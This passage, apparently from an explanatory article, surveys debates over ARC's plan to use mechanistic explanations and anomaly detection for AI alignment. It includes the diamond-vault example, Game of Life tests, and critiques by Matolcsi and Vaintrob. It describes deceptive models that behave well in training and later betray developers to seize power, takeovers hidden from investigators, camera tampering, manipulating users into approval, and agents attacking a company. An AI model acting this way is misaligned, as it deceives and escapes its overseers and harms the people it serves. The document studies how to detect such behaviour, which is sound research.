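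A defender of the plan pointed out in the comments that ordinary training solves a similar problem. By reducing a single loss, gradient descent determines which facts a language model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying them. If ARC could find a loss for explanations that paralleled the training loss, the search would treat a fact as given only where the model did. The analogy is weaker for deception. Training rewards a model for finding simple rules that predict the data, but a search for explanations has to uncover a model's scheming even when that neither improves the predictions nor simplifies anything.

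### The reply from 2026

In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC wrote a long reply to Matolcsi. The writer was apparently Christiano, whose *Returning to ARC* separates "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" in almost the same words. He wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of these questions. He didn't know if Matolcsi would find the answers more comforting, but he said they were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", so ARC would succeed or fail faster.

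The main change is that ARC no longer allows any brute facts inside a purely computational system. In 2025 its researchers thought they might have to take some logical facts as given, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" might then be taken as given too. ARC now holds that everything in the chess example follows from the rules of chess and the programs of the two players. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a certain opponent, a mechanistic estimator should be able to predict this more accurately than playing out many games would.

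He also thinks ARC no longer needs to divide its effort between different things to explain. Its researchers earlier imagined choosing an explanation to suit a particular question. Now they want a single π for the whole network, as in the "train and explain" version of the principle. This π should let the estimator answer typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. The explanation π leaves out endless unstructured details, and the estimator works out more of them as its computing budget grows.

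Facts about the outside world, such as "this calculator gives correct answers", still have to come from data. ARC would learn them as a machine-learning model does, by training a representation of the environment to make good predictions. It would then assume those facts and derive the network's behaviour from them. This raises the problem of dividing effort again, because someone has to choose which facts to learn. The proposed answer is to learn everything about the environment that helps predict the model's loss, which should include at least everything the model could have learned.

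This approach favors the simplest facts that are sufficient, so it doesn't need a strict line between brute facts and other facts. A tiny set of parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. It could be a brute fact about the data if somebody had generated inputs at random and discarded those on which the model misbehaved, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

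The reply answers much of Matolcsi's objection. A chess program involves no outside world, so if ARC can't explain one, it can't say that the behaviour was just an empirical regularity. The gravity example is also much weaker, because π only has to capture the structure that training put into the network, and this network stores the two facts separately. The new claim is easier to test than the old one, although failing to find an explanation would not prove that none exists.

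Christiano replies that real data is not ARC's main focus, that he feels "pretty good" about it, and that ARC could test its ideas quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail in those settings too. This order of work is reasonable, but ARC would still have to deal with real data. In an earlier exchange with Matolcsi, an ARC researcher had conceded that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

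The preference for simple facts may also work less well when the environment contains other AI systems. Developers often train a model on grader-approved outputs from its earlier versions. "The earlier version behaves well" is then partly a fact about the data, and it may be quite simple to state for anyone who already has a similar model. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi about the related case in which an AI builds another AI to do its job. ARC could offer the first AI the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers, but does not promise that the second AI would be aligned.

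Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the whole agenda look much more ambitious. ARC has answered the philosophical objection by making a stronger mathematical claim, so more now depends on the first two ingredients. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### Whether the diamond is there for the normal reason

Even a complete explanation would help answer only questions that people can define. Christiano told a commenter that ARC's tools would never report that a model was "trying" to take over. Developers could instead ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, which should jump when a takeover attempt began. This fails if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. To cover that case, the developers' question needs to refer to the real diamond in the vault, not just to what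 people would see if they looked.

ARC's proposal for doing this is mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it using the vault from ARC's first report (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"):

1. Collect situations in which the cameras show the diamond and in which people are sure that it is really there.
2. Find a mechanistic explanation π of why the model predicts that picture. For instance, the model might represent light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms and into the cameras.
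3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new situation, check whether π still accounts for the prediction.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy should fail the check. The arrangement of atoms normally persists because small disturbances do not change it, but here it persists because someone designed an enormous disturbance to preserve it. ARC finds it plausible to define the diamond not having been stolen as the diamond appearing for the normal reason.

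An anomaly in this sense is an unusual way of processing an input, even if the input looks ordinary. One of ARC's test cases uses the Game of Life on a 100-by-100 grid, with two sensors 50 cells apart along a diagonal. A glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, triggers the first sensor and then the second 200 steps later. Two separate gliders with the right timing produce the same readings. A successful method would distinguish the two cases by examining the inner workings of a model that predicts the sensor readings.

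The same method might catch a deceptive model. During training, such a model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it later betrays its developers, its answers vary for strategic reasons. Developers could flag this as an anomaly, shut the model down and retrain it on that input, if the first betrayal had not already done irreversible harm.

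Whether the alarms are useful depends on what counts as the same reason. Matolcsi imagines a robber who uses a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training set. An honest AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but hardly for the usual reason. If developers define reasons narrowly, they may get a false alarm each time a robber brings a new type of drill. But if they define them broadly, a deceptive model may never trigger an alarm, because it behaves well in training and betrays people later for the same reason, to gain power in the long run.

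ARC's researchers accept that benign surprises would cause some false alarms. Their idea for dealing with these was to remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures ever conflict, since tampering is fragile. If an AI carries out only half of its plan to hack two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty vault, whereas half of an honest plan to guard the diamond may let it be stolen but will leave the cameras in agreement. Matolcsi thought this was clever but only loosely connected to explanations. An honest AI that defends the cameras against a robber would fail the test, since half of its plan would leave one camera undefended, and ARC had no solution to this.

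In an older post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a behaviour occurs because of a given explanation. ARC was spending about a third of its research time on the problem. In 2026 the problem still had no formal conjecture, and Winer wrote that he couldn't begin to say how the method would work. A proof of ARC's other principles would supply π, but not a rule for deciding whether π covers a new case.

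### What to align the model to

Without mechanistic anomaly detection, more depends on the fourth ingredient. Winer wants a precisely defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function can be far too slow to run in practice, because an estimator could reason about it without running it. But nobody has written down a short set of rules that captures morality. The best current plans have the AI defer either to the user's later judgement or to the AI's guess about what an idealized version of the user would want.

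Winer favours a modest combination of these. The AI would keep the user safe, help them learn about the world, and leave hard questions to their future self. An AI could score well by manipulating the user into approving of the result, so training has to reward making the world better, not just making the user think it is better. Winer considers this a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve, and the most neglected part of the agenda. Few people know enough about both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment research to work on it, and ARC won't be able to test any solution for years.

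A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that analysing a model could show whether it had done what people intended. Whether an employee has done what a manager intended depends on why the manager made the request, what the manager was mistaken about, how it affected other people and whether there was time to ask. On this view, a complete account of the employee's brain would not settle these questions, and a complete account of a model's weights would not either. The commenter still thought that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties that people can specify, such as whether a system concealed information or opened files it had no permission to read.

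Christiano made a similar division in answer to another reader. ARC is now explaining phenomena that have precise mathematical definitions, and will later turn to things that people can observe and define easily. The hardest part will be pointing to something like the diamond, which has no good definition. He would like to define it as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

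Other readers asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after release, or for groups of agents that interact over long periods, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face. In principle, one could treat the whole group as a single large computation, but the description of its inputs would then have to cover everything the agents might encounter, which makes the third ingredient harder.

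### Whether explanations can support the plan

Dmitry Vaintrob questioned the foundation of ARC's plan before ARC proposed the matching sampling principle. Jacob Hilton had drawn ARC's agenda as a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom. These supported the estimation of rare outputs and the detection of anomalies, which in turn supported ARC's alignment goals. Vaintrob thought the agenda relied too heavily on heuristic explanations. He compared it to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from ideas about cellular automata, simple programs like the Game of Life. Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with cellular automata at the bottom, but that would not be evidence that they could support the rest.

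Vaintrob likes heuristic arguments as a way to say which parts of a system one can treat as independent. He sees little evidence that a better theory of independence would also show which of two interpretations of a network is more correct, or when a network is behaving unusually. For example, he asked which parts of an image model one should treat as independent to account for the random texture of a cat's fur, and nobody had offered a guess.

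Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his response did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, as opposed to stories people tell about a network. He was less attached to ARC's more specific proposals and thought it had focused too much on the most specific ones. He argued in part that researchers using the usual interpretability methods had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that Darwin would have failed the same test until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops.

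ARC's later results on wide random networks give the foundation some support, but independence assumptions are closest to being true in those networks. Vaintrob's question about trained networks is still open.

Vaintrob also challenged the plan's worst-case attitude, which is to avoid assumptions about networks because further training might break them. He argued that only some assumptions are that fragile, such as the assumption that a certain parameter is exactly zero, which the slightest change would break. Physicists often rely on assumptions that survive any small change and fail only when a system changes enough for people to notice. He expects a theory of networks built on such assumptions to be much more elegant than one that assumes nothing. If he is right, ARC's principles, which cover every architecture and every setting of its parameters, are stronger than safety requires. A theorem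 about networks like those companies actually train might be easier to prove and more useful, but someone would have to check that each new model still met its assumptions.
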